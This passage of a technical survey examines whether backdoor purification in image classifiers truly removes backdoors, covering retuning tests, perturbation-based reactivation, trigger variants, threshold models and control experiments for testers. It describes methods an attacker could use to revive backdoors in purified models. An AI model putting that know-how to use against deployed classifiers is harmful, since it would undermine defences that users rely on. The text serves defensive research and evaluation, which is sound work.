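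Using a separately trained clean model as the zero point may also inflate the coefficient. A purified model inherits its weights from the backdoored model, so the two could respond similarly for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, just as a clean model would resemble a fine-tuned copy of itself. A model after exact purification would be a useful comparison because it also inherits those weights but has learned to ignore the trigger.

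Calculating the coefficient requires the trigger, the original backdoored model and a clean model. The coefficient can help researchers compare purifiers, but a defender who has only a suspicious model can't calculate it.

### Relearning a backdoor after purification

Min and colleagues tested for residual backdoors by training purified models further instead of changing the trigger. They trained each model for five more epochs on 1,000 images, only a few of which had the original trigger and the attacker's label. For CIFAR-10, the number of triggered images ranged from one for blended noise to ten for SSBA, compared with 2,500 in the original poisoned dataset. If a purified model relearns the backdoor much faster than a clean model learns it, part of the backdoor probably survived purification.

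The table gives success rates averaged over four attacks on ResNet-18: BadNets, blended noise, SSBA, and Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack. Each attack poisoned 5% of the original training images. PAM is Min and colleagues' own purifier.

| Model | Before retuning | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| i-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
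| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| BTI | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| PAM | 2.2% | 4.6% |

The difference between the clean model and the models purified by the five existing methods is much larger than in Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, but it depends on the small number of triggered images. Min and colleagues report that using ten BadNets images rather than five would have raised the attack's success rate on the clean model considerably. The test therefore measures how quickly a model learns the backdoor, and an attack that ran longer or used more triggered images could plant one in any model.

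Retuning also requires control over the weights, and it does not show that the purified model responds to any variant of the trigger before the attacker changes the weights. It is most relevant to people who download a purified model and train it further on data they haven't checked.

To explain the difference, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each purified model with those of the backdoored model it came from:

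mixed weights = (1 − t) · backdoored weights + t · purified weights

The mixture is the purified model at t = 1 and the backdoored model at t = 0. With the existing purifiers, the success rate rose above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture. With exact purification, it stayed low until the backdoored model's share exceeded 80%. The existing purifiers seem to stop soon after the original trigger fails, at weights from which a little training can restore the backdoor.

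### Reactivating a backdoor through the image

Min and colleagues then tried to reproduce the effect of retuning by altering only the image. They trained a small network to change each pixel value by at most 16 steps on a 255-step scale, so that the purified model would respond to the altered image as its retuned version responded to the original. Unlike Zhu and colleagues' variants, these changes differ from image to image, so there is no single new trigger.

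On CIFAR-10, the changes raised the average attack success rate on triggered images by 66 percentage points across five purifiers. Images with similar changes but no trigger were rarely classified as the target class. The changes had little effect on clean models, even when the trigger was present. The attack on the purified models therefore depended on both the trigger and the models' weights.

The low rates on clean models and clean images are partly a result of how the search was designed. In an earlier version, the changes fooled clean models too, so Min and colleagues added a penalty for changes that also worked on a model after exact purification, which stood in for a clean model. They also trained the changes to leave clean images in their correct classes. Purified models still respond to some changes that clean models ignore, but any two networks can differ in this way, so this alone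 doesn't prove that a residual backdoor is the cause.

Although Min and colleagues call the attack query-based, they prepared it with a retuned copy of the purified model, which requires access to the weights. When they prepared the changes on a model treated with one purifier and used them on models treated with other purifiers, the average success rate was 32%. This figure better indicates what an attacker could do without access to the purified model.

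### Purifiers designed to remove more of the backdoor

Min and colleagues based PAM on their finding that exact purification moves a model further from its backdoored weights. PAM trains the model to give the correct labels to images containing triggers that BTI has reconstructed. At each step, it temporarily moves the weights back towards the backdoored model, calculates a correction there and applies it to the weights from before the move. The backdoor is stronger at the temporary weights, so training continues to weaken it even after the current model has stopped responding to the triggers.

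PAM also kept success rates low after retuning on other networks and datasets. With 5% of the images poisoned, the rates averaged 5.0% on ResNet-50, 4.5% on DenseNet-161, 1.0% on CIFAR-100 and 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet. PAM was least effective against SSBA, which still succeeded about 14% of the time on both ResNet-50 and Tiny ImageNet. PAM lowered clean accuracy by about two points on CIFAR-10 and five on Tiny ImageNet.

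On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues used a larger temporary move in PAM for BadNets and label-consistent attacks than for the other two attacks. A defender wouldn't know which attack to expect, but Min and colleagues report that results varied little above a certain size, and they suggest using clean accuracy to choose the size. Their main test of altered images covers the five existing purifiers but not PAM, so PAM's resistance to retuning is not yet evidence that it also resists optimised variants of the trigger.

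Iwahana and colleagues' 2025 purifier works on the signals entering the model's final layer. For each class, it calculates the smallest shift in these signals that, applied equally to all clean images, would make the model assign them to that class. Backdoor training tends to make this shift unusually small for the target class, so the defender can identify it. The defender then fine-tunes the model so that it still classifies images correctly when their signals shift in that direction.

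This reduced the standard attacks' average success rate to 2.4% on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and to 0.4% on Tiny ImageNet. The highest rate was 10.9%, for BadNets on CIFAR-10. The training targets an internal shift rather than a particular pattern of pixels, so it might also protect against moved or strengthened triggers that cause the same shift. However, an optimised variant could push the signals in a different direction. Success rates for the standard attacks can't show whether either would happen.

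## How fragile triggers and surviving backdoors fit together

Li and colleagues found that moving a trigger by a few pixels can stop it from activating a working backdoor. Yet an altered trigger can sometimes work on a purified model that no longer responds to the original. These results are compatible because a backdoor can remain in a model even when a trigger fails. A classifier outputs the class with the highest score, so a trigger that raises the target class's score without making it the highest doesn't change the output.

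### Firing and presence

A backdoor fires when the trigger makes the model output the target class. It is present when the model still links the trigger to the target class, so the trigger raises that class's score more than it would in a clean model. The attack success rate measures only how often the backdoor fires, so Zhu and colleagues added a separate coefficient to measure whether it is present, and Min and colleagues tested how fast purified models relearn it.

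The comparison with a clean model is necessary because some patterns also work on models without a backdoor. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) discusses universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that make an unmodified model assign almost any image to a class the attacker chose. To find one, the attacker looks for a feature the model already associates with that class, whereas poisoning adds a new feature during training. A successful new pattern therefore doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. The model may still have one even if a trigger fails.

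In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) tested for the presence of a backdoor by editing the network. For each of 33 backdoored transformers whose triggers worked at least 90% of the time, they calculated the trigger's average effect on the network's activations. This average is called a direction, and it is a list of numbers with one entry for each activation. Adding the direction to the activations for images without the trigger produced the target class 93.7% of the time on average.

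They then removed the direction from the weights:

new weights = W − r · rᵀ · W

Here W is a layer's weight matrix and r is the direction, scaled to length 1. The subtracted term is the part of the layer's output that lies along r, so the edited layer can no longer add anything in that direction. The edit reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, and clean accuracy only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The exception was the blended attack on CIFAR-100, which the edit did not reliably remove.

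The edit changed the output, so this result is better evidence of a cause than a similarity between activations. However, calculating the direction requires the trigger, and Karayalçin and colleagues did not apply the method to purified models.

### A threshold model

A one-line model, meant only as an illustration, can produce both a fragile trigger and a surviving backdoor:

target score − best rival's score = w · s − 4

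The network registers a trigger strength s, which is 1 for the original trigger. The weight w measures how strongly the network links the trigger to the target class. Without a trigger, the highest-scoring other class leads the target class by 4. The backdoor fires when ws − 4 is positive, or s > 4/w.

How strongly a network responds to a trigger can differ from how much the trigger changes the image. A patch changes just as many pixels after it is moved, but a network that learned it in one corner may respond to it only weakly elsewhere.

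| Model | Trigger | s | w · s − 4 | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, w = 10 | Original | 1 | +6 | Yes |
| Backdoored, w = 10 | Moved | 0.35 | −0.5 | No |
| Purified, w = 3.2 | Original | 1 | −0.8 | No |
| Purified, w = 3.2 | Moved | 0.35 | −2.88 | No |
| Purified, w = 3.2 | Strengthened | 1.5 | +0.8 | Yes |

Purification raises the strength needed from 0.4 to 1.25. The original trigger now falls short, just as the moved trigger did before purification, but a stronger variant still works. If purification had cut w to 0, no strength would be enough. If it had cut w to 0.4, the trigger would need a strength of 10, which may be impossible in a real image. If so, the backdoor would still exist, but an attacker who can change only the image couldn't use it.

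Attack success rates are rarely exactly 0% or 100% because the best rival's lead varies between images. Suppose the lead is spread evenly between 3 and 5. On the backdoored model, the original trigger succeeds on every image and the moved trigger on 25%. On the purified model, the original trigger succeeds on 10% and the strengthened trigger on 90%. A small difference in registered strength near the threshold can therefore change the success rate greatly, as in the steep parts of Lin and colleagues' strength grids.

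How much an attacker can strengthen a trigger depends on its type. A cartoon blended in at an opacity of 0.1 can be made much more opaque. A patch already at full opacity can be strengthened only by making it larger, increasing its contrast or adding copies. A black-and-white patch already has maximum contrast, and enlarging a patch doesn't always help.

Adding a moved copy of the trigger might help even if the copy is too weak to work alone. If registered strengths add up, the original and the copy have a combined strength of 1.35. On the purified model, this gives 3.2 × 1.35 − 4 = +0.32, so the pair activates the backdoor although neither patch does so alone. This is a prediction from the illustration, not an experimental result, and real networks may not add strengths this way.

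Min and colleagues' test with noise at twice its training opacity gives a rough idea of how much purification can weaken a link. If doubling the opacity doubles s, the backdoor stays inactive only when w has fallen from its original 10 to below 2, a drop of more than 80%. The purifiers in that test would then have weakened the link much more than the purifier in the table.

### Unlearning only one pattern

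Under the threshold model, purification weakens the response to every variant by the same proportion. Unlearning can be more selective, because it targets one pattern and the classifier may still respond to similar ones.

Suppose unlearning cuts w to 2 for the original patch but only to 8 for the same patch in another colour, which registers at a strength of 0.7. The two kinds of purification then give different results:

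| Trigger on the purified model | Same weakening for all variants (w = 3.2) | Selective unlearning (w = 2 or 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, s = 1 | −0.8, fails | −2, fails |
| Strengthened original, s = 1.5 | +0.8, works | −1, fails |
| Recoloured, s = 0.7 | −1.76, fails | +1.6, works |

If purification weakens every response equally, the variants keep the same order from most to least effective, and a variant can succeed where the original trigger fails only if the model responds to it more strongly. After selective unlearning, a variant that was weaker than the original can become more effective than it, and strengthening the original may not help. In both cases, a variant that works after purification should also have worked before it. Testing the same variants before and after purification to see whether their order changes could help distinguish the two cases, although a real purifier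 may do some of each.

Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, found evidence of selective unlearning. They backdoored CIFAR-10 models with 3×3 patches stamped at random places, so the models did not depend on one position. When they searched a backdoored model for its trigger from several random starting points, they found a continuous range of working patches, many of which worked better than the patch used in training.

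They then compared two ways of unlearning the backdoor. One used a single patch reconstructed from the model, and the other used a generator, a small network trained to produce as wide a variety of working patches as possible. The original triggers had success rates of 92.3% to 99.8% before unlearning, 2.4% to 51.4% after unlearning with the single patch, and 1.2% to 5.9% after unlearning with the generator's patches.

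The 51.4% result shows that a model can unlearn one working pattern and still respond to another. In that case, the defender unlearned a variant and the original trigger survived, which is the reverse of the usual concern. The 2.4% result shows that unlearning one pattern can also suppress others, so unlearning is not always selective.

Backdoored models can also respond to patches that look unlike the trigger. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) searched for such patches without using the original trigger. They added a noise-removing network to the classifier and averaged its predictions over many noisy copies of an image. Large adversarial changes to images then contained visible blotches, often in the trigger's colours. A person chose a suspicious region and made a patch by cropping it or copying its colour.

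On a five-class ImageNet classifier, the best patches succeeded 89.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the original trigger. In a user study, people unfamiliar with backdoors used the method on classifiers from TrojAI, a collection of clean and poisoned models for testing defences. Their patches succeeded 97% of the time on poisoned models and 6% on clean ones.

These patches probably exploited the backdoor, given the low rate on clean models, but only five people used this version of the method. A defender who unlearns one trigger may therefore have many other working patterns to suppress. Sun and colleagues did not purify the models, so the results don't show which patches would survive a defence.

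### When a variant must work

*Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition that guarantees a variant of the training trigger will work. The paper uses the model's representation of each image, the list of numbers from which the model calculates the class scores. Each representation is a point in a space with many dimensions, so we can measure the distance between an image's representation with the variant and its representation with the training trigger.

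| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| γ | the target score minus the best rival's score at the average representation of images with the training trigger |
| L | the most that any class's score can change per unit of distance |
| a | the distance between the average representations for the variant and the training trigger |
| r | the radius around the variant's average that contains all but a small share δ of its images |
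| ρ | a + r, the furthest that those images can be from the training trigger's average |

An image with the variant is usually within r of the variant's average, which is a distance a from the training trigger's average. The image is therefore at most ρ from the training trigger's average. Over that distance, the target score can fall by at most Lρ, and the best rival's score can rise by at most Lρ. The remaining gap is at least γ − 2Lρ, so the variant works on at least a share 1 − δ of images if

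γ > 2Lρ

For example, let γ be 6, L be 2, and a and r both be 0.5. Then ρ is 1, and the gap is at least 6 − 4 = 2, so the variant must work. If a rises to 1.5, the lower limit becomes 6 − 8 = −2, so the variant is no longer guaranteed to work. It still may, because the calculation assumes the worst case, in which the target score falls and the rival's score rises as fast as possible.

The condition depends on distances between representations, not on how similar two triggers look. Moving a trigger slightly can stop it from working if the move changes the representation a lot. A patch with a different design can still work if the network represents it like the original.

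The condition can't predict whether a variant will reactivate a purified backdoor. When the original trigger fails at its average representation, γ is negative and 2Lρ is still at least zero, so no variant can meet the condition. A variant can then work only by moving the representation in a direction that helps the attack, and the condition uses only the distance moved.

Feng and colleagues did not estimate L, so their experiments test the general idea rather than the exact inequality. Their attacker trains a substitute model on separate data and uses it to design a faint trigger whose representations form a tight cluster. The attacker then poisons the victim's training data with only that trigger and uses the substitute to choose variants with similar representations.

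The table shows results for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 1% of the training images poisoned. None of the variants appeared in the training data.

| Test trigger | Attack success rate | Gap from training trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Training trigger | 99.5% | – |
| Variants from a trained generator | 97.1% | 2.4 points |
| Random variants, filtered by representation | 93.5% | 6.0 points |
| Random variants, unfiltered | 75.0% | 24.5 points |
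| Variants outside the permitted range | 10.1% | 89.4 points |

Filtering random variants by their representations raised the success rate from 75% to 93.5%, which supports the idea that similarity inside the network matters. The variants outside the permitted range probably had no effect, since their 10.1% success rate is close to the floor expected for CIFAR-10 when target-class images are counted. Feng and colleagues define the success rate without those images, but they may have included them here.

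They tested the generator's variants on 75 combinations of dataset, network and poisoning rate. The gap was at most 5.4 points overall and 3.5 points with 1% poisoning. These triggers were designed to have working variants, so a plain white square may tolerate much less change. The published tables also omit the variants' success rates on clean models, which would show how much of the effect required poisoning.

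Feng and colleagues plot and discuss the results for defended models without giving figures for the gap. They report that the variants generally had higher success rates against defences that clean the input image than against FST and two methods that change how a model learns its representations. These stronger defences often reduced clean accuracy more. The comparison suggests that changing representations can suppress many variants at once, but it doesn't show whether the variants survived better than the training trigger.

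### Searching along a backdoor direction

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, make a broader claim. They argue that poisoning creates a "backdoor region" among a model's representations, that many different patterns can reach it, and that defences often leave it intact. (*SoK*, the 2023 paper on matched triggers, also has Abad as its first author, but the results below come from the 2026 paper.)

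They estimated a backdoor direction in convolutional networks from the representations just before the final layer:

d = (average with the trigger − average without it) / length of that difference

To check the direction d, they shifted the representations of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along it in a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, using increasing fractions of the trigger's usual effect. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% with no shift to about 90% at 0.6 of the full shift and nearly 100% at the full shift. Most of the increase happened between 0.3 and 0.7.

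This curve resembles the threshold model, in which a weakly registered trigger does little and a somewhat stronger one changes the output, but its S shape follows largely from the final layer's design. That layer computes weighted sums, so equal steps along d change the gap between two scores by equal amounts. Converting the scores to probabilities turns a steadily rising gap into an S-shaped curve. Any direction that raises the target score enough would produce a similar curve, including the direction from ordinary pictures of other classes to ordinary pictures of the target class. Abad and colleagues did not test such a direction for comparison.

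They then took clean images, without the original trigger, and searched for a separate small change to each one that would both raise the target class's probability and move the representation along d. They tried this on CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 models after two defences, BAN and NAD. BAN fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons in ways chosen to cause errors. NAD here used a teacher trained on unpoisoned data.

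| Attack | After BAN, original → optimised | After NAD, original → optimised |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% → 80.9% | 8.9% → 63.4% |
| Blended | 9.4% → 87.5% | 7.9% → 79.1% |
| WaNet | 8.6% → 82.0% | 10.4% → 68.1% |
| Input-Aware | 21.1% → 74.2% | 10.4% → 85.0% |

Clean models gave a success rate of about 10% with the original triggers, so a rate near 10% means no response to the trigger. Optimised variants succeeded 63% to 87% of the time on models that barely responded to the original trigger, except for the Input-Aware model after BAN.

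Abad and colleagues also unlearned the exact trigger by fine-tuning models on triggered images with correct labels. This reduced the original trigger's success to around chance, except for the Input-Aware attack, but trigger variants found before the unlearning often still worked. This would happen if the unlearning removed only the model's response to the exact trigger. It would also happen if the variants were acting as ordinary adversarial changes, because teaching a model to ignore one patch does little to protect it against other small changes.

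Min and colleagues' exact purification works in much the same way, and their treated models relearned the backdoor no faster than a clean model learned it. They retrained the models only with the original trigger, so other patterns might still activate the backdoor. Even so, this result is hard to reconcile with a backdoor that survives intact.

In another experiment, Abad and colleagues fine-tuned models on the optimised variants with correct labels. Afterwards, the variants still succeeded 97.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 with the BadNets attack. They concluded that the backdoor region is too broad to remove one trigger at a time. But the variants differed from image to image, so the model had no single pattern to unlearn.

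### Whether the optimised variants use the backdoor

Abad and colleagues first define the backdoor region as a subset of the representations that the model assigns to the target class, and later as the entire set. Under the later definition, the region includes ordinary pictures of the target class and any adversarial example that the model assigns to that class. Clean models would have such a region too, so the claim that many patterns can reach it adds little to the well-known fact that adversarial examples exist.

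Requiring the search to follow d does not solve this problem. Abad and colleagues found that moving along d strongly raised the target class's score and barely changed the others. A search aimed only at producing the target class will therefore tend to move along d, even if it uses nothing the poisoning created.

A comparison by Abad and colleagues suggests that using d to guide the search added little. They also ran a plain search, which tried to produce the target class without considering d. They report results for both searches on ResNet-18, across three datasets and four attacks, at the largest permitted change of 32 steps on the 255-step pixel scale. The plain search did at least as well in all twelve cases. For BadNets on TinyImageNet, it succeeded 93.2% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the guided search. Abad and colleagues take the similar results to mean that both searches reach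 the backdoor region, but both could equally be finding ordinary adversarial examples.

An optimised search on clean models could help separate these explanations. Abad and colleagues report no such search in the main paper or its appendix, and tested clean models only with the original triggers. Those models did not respond, which shows that the original trigger needs poisoning to work, but the optimised variants might work without it.

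The missing comparison with clean models matters a great deal at these limits. Zhu and colleagues' search succeeded 85% of the time on clean CIFAR-10 models, even with one pattern for all images and a limit of about 13 steps. Abad and colleagues could choose a new change for every image, which is easier. They give the limit as 32 steps in the main text and 8 in the appendix, so it is unclear which applied to the defended models. Even with the smaller limit, their success rates of 63% to 87% might not exceed those for a clean model.

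The result also depends on the layer at which researchers measure the backdoor direction. Karayalçin and colleagues ran an adversarial search on backdoored transformers and compared the resulting shifts with the backdoor direction at every layer. In the middle layers, changes that led to the target class followed the backdoor direction for WaNet and for BPP, an attack that slightly reduces an image's colour depth. For BadNets, the changes resembled the backdoor direction only near the end of the network, and less closely. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute that late resemblance mostly to the prediction itself, since images assigned to the same class tend to have similar final representations.

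Abad and colleagues measured the direction at only one point, just before the final layer, where this effect is strongest. Their networks were convolutional, so the transformer results may not carry over to them exactly. But the difference between WaNet and BadNets suggests that adversarial searches may exploit some backdoors and bypass others.

Searches that accept any wrong class provide another clue, because they don't favour the target. In *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) found that backdoored CIFAR-10 models classified more than 40% of the adversarial examples from these searches as the target class. On clean models, the examples were spread evenly over the other nine classes, at about 11% each. This suggests that a backdoor can make the target class unusually easy to reach.

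Mu and colleagues also analysed a linear classifier whose trigger is a fixed pattern added to the image. They proved that a minimum share of an adversarial change must lie along the trigger, but even in the most favourable case this minimum is only about 38% of the change's length. That is far more than the roughly 2% expected from a random direction in a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values across its three colour channels, but the change can still differ from the trigger. Deep networks are not linear, so the proof supports the explanation but doesn't establish it for them.

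Abad and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10. The target was among the classes their untargeted search produced least often, at 1.03% for WaNet. Their WaNet trigger worked only 60% of the time, so that backdoor may have been too weak to affect the search. Weakness can't explain the BadNets result, because that trigger worked 97% of the time and the search still did not produce its target class unusually often. In Karayalçin and colleagues' experiments, CIFAR-10 transformers behaved more like Mu and colleagues' models, while on CIFAR-100 the target was often not the most common wrong class. The number of classes may matter, but it can't explain why two groups disagree about CIFAR-10.

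The weight edit that Karayalçin and colleagues used on transformers could test this more directly. Researchers could remove the backdoor direction from a purified model, search again for optimised variants under the same limits, and make an equivalent edit to a clean model for comparison. If the variants depend on a residual backdoor, their success rate should fall much more on the purified model than on the clean one.

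## What an untested trigger variant can reveal about a model

A tester can probe a purified model by stamping a trigger variant on images from outside the target class and counting how many the model assigns to that class. Neither a high nor a low count is conclusive alone, so the tester needs comparisons with other models and other patterns to find the cause.

### Reasons why a model may respond

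A purified model may respond to a variant because of a residual backdoor or because of ordinary adversarial weakness. Zhu and colleagues often found effective changes on clean models too. This ambiguity mainly affects optimised variants, because simply moving a patch is unlikely to produce such a change by chance.

The pattern may also resemble the target class. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a clean ImageNet model that classified 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, another kind of bird, when they had a 25×25-pixel patch in the corner. The patch shows something like a junco's eye and beak, so the model probably responds to it for the same reason it recognises juncos. Patterns like this are called natural triggers.

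Natural triggers are common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found 315 natural backdoors in 56 normally trained models from the internet. Some probably come from accidents in the training data. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues) gives the example of a face dataset in which one person always wears a distinctive pair of glasses. A clean model trained on this dataset may identify anyone in those glasses as that person, just as if an attacker had used the glasses as a trigger.

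A variant can also hide the object in the image. If the model tends to predict the target class when it can't recognise an object, the attack success rate rises even without a link between the trigger and that class.

Purification can damage a model and produce a false response. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad et al., 2025) reports more than 3,000 experiments with backdoor defences, some of them on models without a backdoor. After purification with NAD, unpoisoned ImageNet models had an average attack success rate of 50% and an accuracy of 0.1%. With 1,000 classes, a model that gives every image the same class has an accuracy of 0.1%. The average attack success rate could be 50% because half of these models always output the target class and the other half always output a different one.

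### A control for each explanation

The table matches each explanation to a comparison that can test it.

| Explanation | Control | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Residual backdoor | The model before purification | It responded to the variant too |
| Adversarial weakness | Clean models, and other classes as targets | Clean models respond as often, or other classes are just as easy to reach |
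| Resemblance to the target class | The same variant on clean models | Clean models respond as often |
| Damage to the image | A different patch of equal size and strength | The different patch works as often |
| Damage from purification | Clean models put through the same purification | They respond as often |

When Sun and colleagues searched for alternative triggers, they used patches cropped at random from adversarial images as a control. On their five-class ImageNet model, these patches succeeded only 11% of the time, far less often than the best patch chosen by a person. All the patches were 30×30 pixels, so hiding that much of a picture was not enough to produce the target class. In the user study, random patches succeeded 8% of the time on poisoned models and 3% on clean ones.

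A control patch should match the variant in opacity and contrast as well as area. A plain grey square changes most photographs less than a black-and-white pattern of the same size, so if the square didn't change the model's prediction, that would be little evidence about the damage the pattern causes.

The tester can use the other classes as a control. For a plain variant, the tester records every class the model outputs. Suppose a variant makes the model misclassify 200 of 1,000 images. If 190 of those go to the attacker's class, the variant pushes images towards that class. If the 200 are spread over all the wrong classes, damage to the image is the more likely cause. For an optimised variant, the tester repeats the search with each of the other classes as the target and checks whether the attacker's class is easier to reach.

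*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports tests of optimised changes to triggered traffic-sign images on models purified with three methods. SAU was best at keeping these images out of the target class, but the share of images classified correctly differed little between the methods. After SAU, more of the misclassified images went to other wrong classes, which the attack success rate alone would not show.

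If a variant works on a purified model because part of the backdoor remains, it should usually have worked before purification too. If it didn't, purification may have created the response. A variant that worked both before and after purification could still be a natural trigger, so the tester also needs to try it on clean models.

The best clean models for this comparison have the same architecture and training data as the purified model, minus the poison, and have gone through the same purification. Purification can change a clean model a great deal. On CIFAR-100, Abad and colleagues' unpoisoned models averaged about 80% accuracy without a defence, 68% after NAD and 40% after i-BAU. Someone who compared the purified model with untreated clean models could mistake such changes for a residual backdoor.

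A network's internal features can provide further evidence of whether a trigger is natural. EX-RAY starts with a trigger, found by another program, that makes the model assign images of one class to another. It looks for the smallest set of internal features that, when swapped between images of the two classes, also swaps the model's answers. It then does the same for images with and without the trigger. If the two sets overlap heavily, the trigger probably works by imitating the target class, and EX-RAY treats it as natural.

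On models from the TrojAI competition, EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of a leading detector's false alarms on clean models, but it also increased the number of missed backdoors by up to 30%. An attacker could probably avoid EX-RAY by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class, because the planted and natural features would then overlap.

### Optimised variants need a new search on every control model

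A tester can stamp the same plain variant on images for every model, because nobody designed it for a specific one. An optimisation search, however, adapts a variant to the weaknesses of one network, and another network may have equally serious weaknesses elsewhere.

Suppose a search on a purified model finds a variant that succeeds 80% of the time on that model but only 15% of the time on a clean one. If a new search on the clean model finds a different variant that succeeds 78% of the time, the two models are almost equally vulnerable. The gap between 80% and 15% then shows that the first variant transfers poorly, and is not strong evidence of a residual backdoor.

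Each search should have the same limit on the size of the changes and the same number of steps, starting points and images. The tester should then measure success on new images, because a search can find a pattern that works only on the images it used. If the search on the purified model includes the original trigger, the searches on the control models should include it too.

A penalty in the search can also bias the comparison. Min and colleagues penalised changes that worked on a stand-in for a clean model, so a fair search on a clean model would need a different stand-in, such as a second clean model.

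### An invented example

Suppose a defender has purified a CIFAR-10 model whose backdoor was triggered by a 3×3 patch in one corner of the image. A tester moves the patch to the opposite corner and stamps it on 1,000 test images, none from the target class. The tester also trains 20 clean models from different random starting weights and purifies them the same way. The numbers are invented.

| Model and pattern | Images assigned to the target class |
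|---|---|
| Purified model, no patch | 0.8% |
| Purified model, original trigger | 2% |
| Purified model, moved trigger | 10% |
| Purified model, different patch in the new place | 1.5% |
| Model before purification, moved trigger | 60% |
| 20 purified clean models, moved trigger | 0.5% to 4% |

The different patch rarely produces the target class, so damage to the image can't explain most of the 10%. The clean models respond less than the purified model, so a natural trigger and damage from purification are both less likely explanations. The moved trigger also worked before purification. A residual backdoor is therefore the most likely explanation, although it is too weak for an attacker to rely on this variant.

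The purified model's rank gives a rough measure of the evidence that the poisoning made a lasting difference. If it made none, each of the 21 models would be equally likely to have the highest rate, so the purified model would have a 1 in 21 chance, or 4.8%, of ranking first. If one clean model had scored higher, the chance of ranking second or better would be 2 in 21, or 9.5%. A tester would need 99 clean models to reduce the chance of ranking first to 1 in 100.

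The 4.8% is the chance of getting this ranking if there is no real difference. The chance that the model is free of a backdoor is a different quantity, because it also depends on how likely a residual backdoor was before the test. The calculation assumes that the clean models are comparable and that the tester chose the variant before seeing any results.

Sampling error is a separate source of uncertainty, because 1,000 images only approximate the model's rate over all similar images. For a rate of 10%, the standard error is

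√(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095

or about 0.95 percentage points. The rate over all similar images is then probably between about 8% and 12%. Sampling error is unlikely to account for the gap between 10% and the highest clean model's 4%.

Testing 10,000 images would reduce the standard error to 0.3 points, but the tester needs more models to measure how much the rate varies between them. Abad and colleagues repeated a BadNets experiment on CIFAR-100 ten times for each defence. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied considerably for more than half of them. A defender who purifies a model only once may therefore get an unusually good or bad result.

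### When the model does not respond

A variant's failure after purification is informative mainly if the variant worked before. Li and colleagues' mirrored patch succeeded about 1% of the time on models whose backdoor still worked fully, so a similar rate after purification would be almost no evidence that the defender had removed anything. If a variant's success rate falls from 98% before purification to 1% after, purification has clearly changed how the model responds to that variant.

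A calculation with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a tester initially thinks that a residual backdoor is as likely as not, and that a model without one fails to respond to the variant 98% of the time. If the variant never worked, a model with a residual backdoor also fails to respond 98% of the time, so the result leaves the probability at 50%. Now suppose the variant worked before purification, and a model with a residual backdoor would fail to respond only 40% of the time. The probability of a residual backdoor after no response is then

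0.40 / (0.40 + 0.98) ≈ 29%

The 40% is hard to know in practice, but a tester could estimate it on models whose backdoors have been only partly removed. Min and colleagues' mixtures of backdoored and purified weights would be suitable, because the tester can choose how much of the backdoored model to include. A variant that works only when the mixture is almost entirely the backdoored model is a poor test for a weak residual backdoor.

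The tester should also check that the model still recognises ordinary images, because a model that can't may fail to respond to a variant for that reason. After i-BAU, Abad and colleagues' unpoisoned ImageNet models had an average attack success rate of 0.1%, which would look excellent on its own, but their accuracy was only 1.2%.

Even strong evidence that a trigger fails applies only to the variants tested. If none of 1,000 stamped images produces the target class, the success rate for that variant on similar images is probably below 0.3%, but the same patch could have a much higher success rate in another position or colour.

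### Choosing which variants to test

The number of possible variants grows quickly. A 3×3 patch fits in 900 positions on a 32×32 image, and nine opacities from 0.2 to 1.0 bring the total to 8,100 combinations. Testing each on 1,000 images takes 8.1 million classifications per model, or about 170 million for the purified model and 20 clean ones. Ten alternative colours would multiply this by ten.

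A large search also produces misleading results by chance. If the purified model were no different from the 20 clean models, it would still have the highest rate for about 386 of the 8,100 combinations on average. A tester who reported only one of these could make a harmless model look backdoored. To avoid this, the tester can rank the models once, using a single number for each, such as its highest rate over all the combinations. If there is no real difference, the purified model's chance of coming first is then 1 in 21 again.

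The highest of many measured success rates also tends to be higher than that variant's true rate. Suppose every variant has a true success rate of 1%, and the tester measures 8,100 variants, each on a separate sample of 1,000 images. The highest measured rate will typically be about 2.4%. The tester can correct for this by using one set of images to find the most successful variant and another to measure its success rate.

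Choosing a smaller set of variants before testing may be more practical. The set should include variants that worked before purification, since their failure is more informative, and changes that an attacker could easily make. The spacing of the positions also matters, because Pasquini and Böhme found local peaks at shifts of eight pixels, so a grid with steps of eight could hit the peaks or miss them all.

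Testers should leave some trigger variants out of purification so they can test the model on them afterwards. A model trained to ignore a patch in 50 positions will probably ignore it in those positions, and perhaps in neighbouring ones. Testing other positions shows whether the effect extends further. A stricter test leaves out a whole kind of change, for example by purifying with moved patches and then testing recoloured ones. Testers should not adjust the purifier after seeing these results, because the variants would then have influenced the purification they are meant to test.

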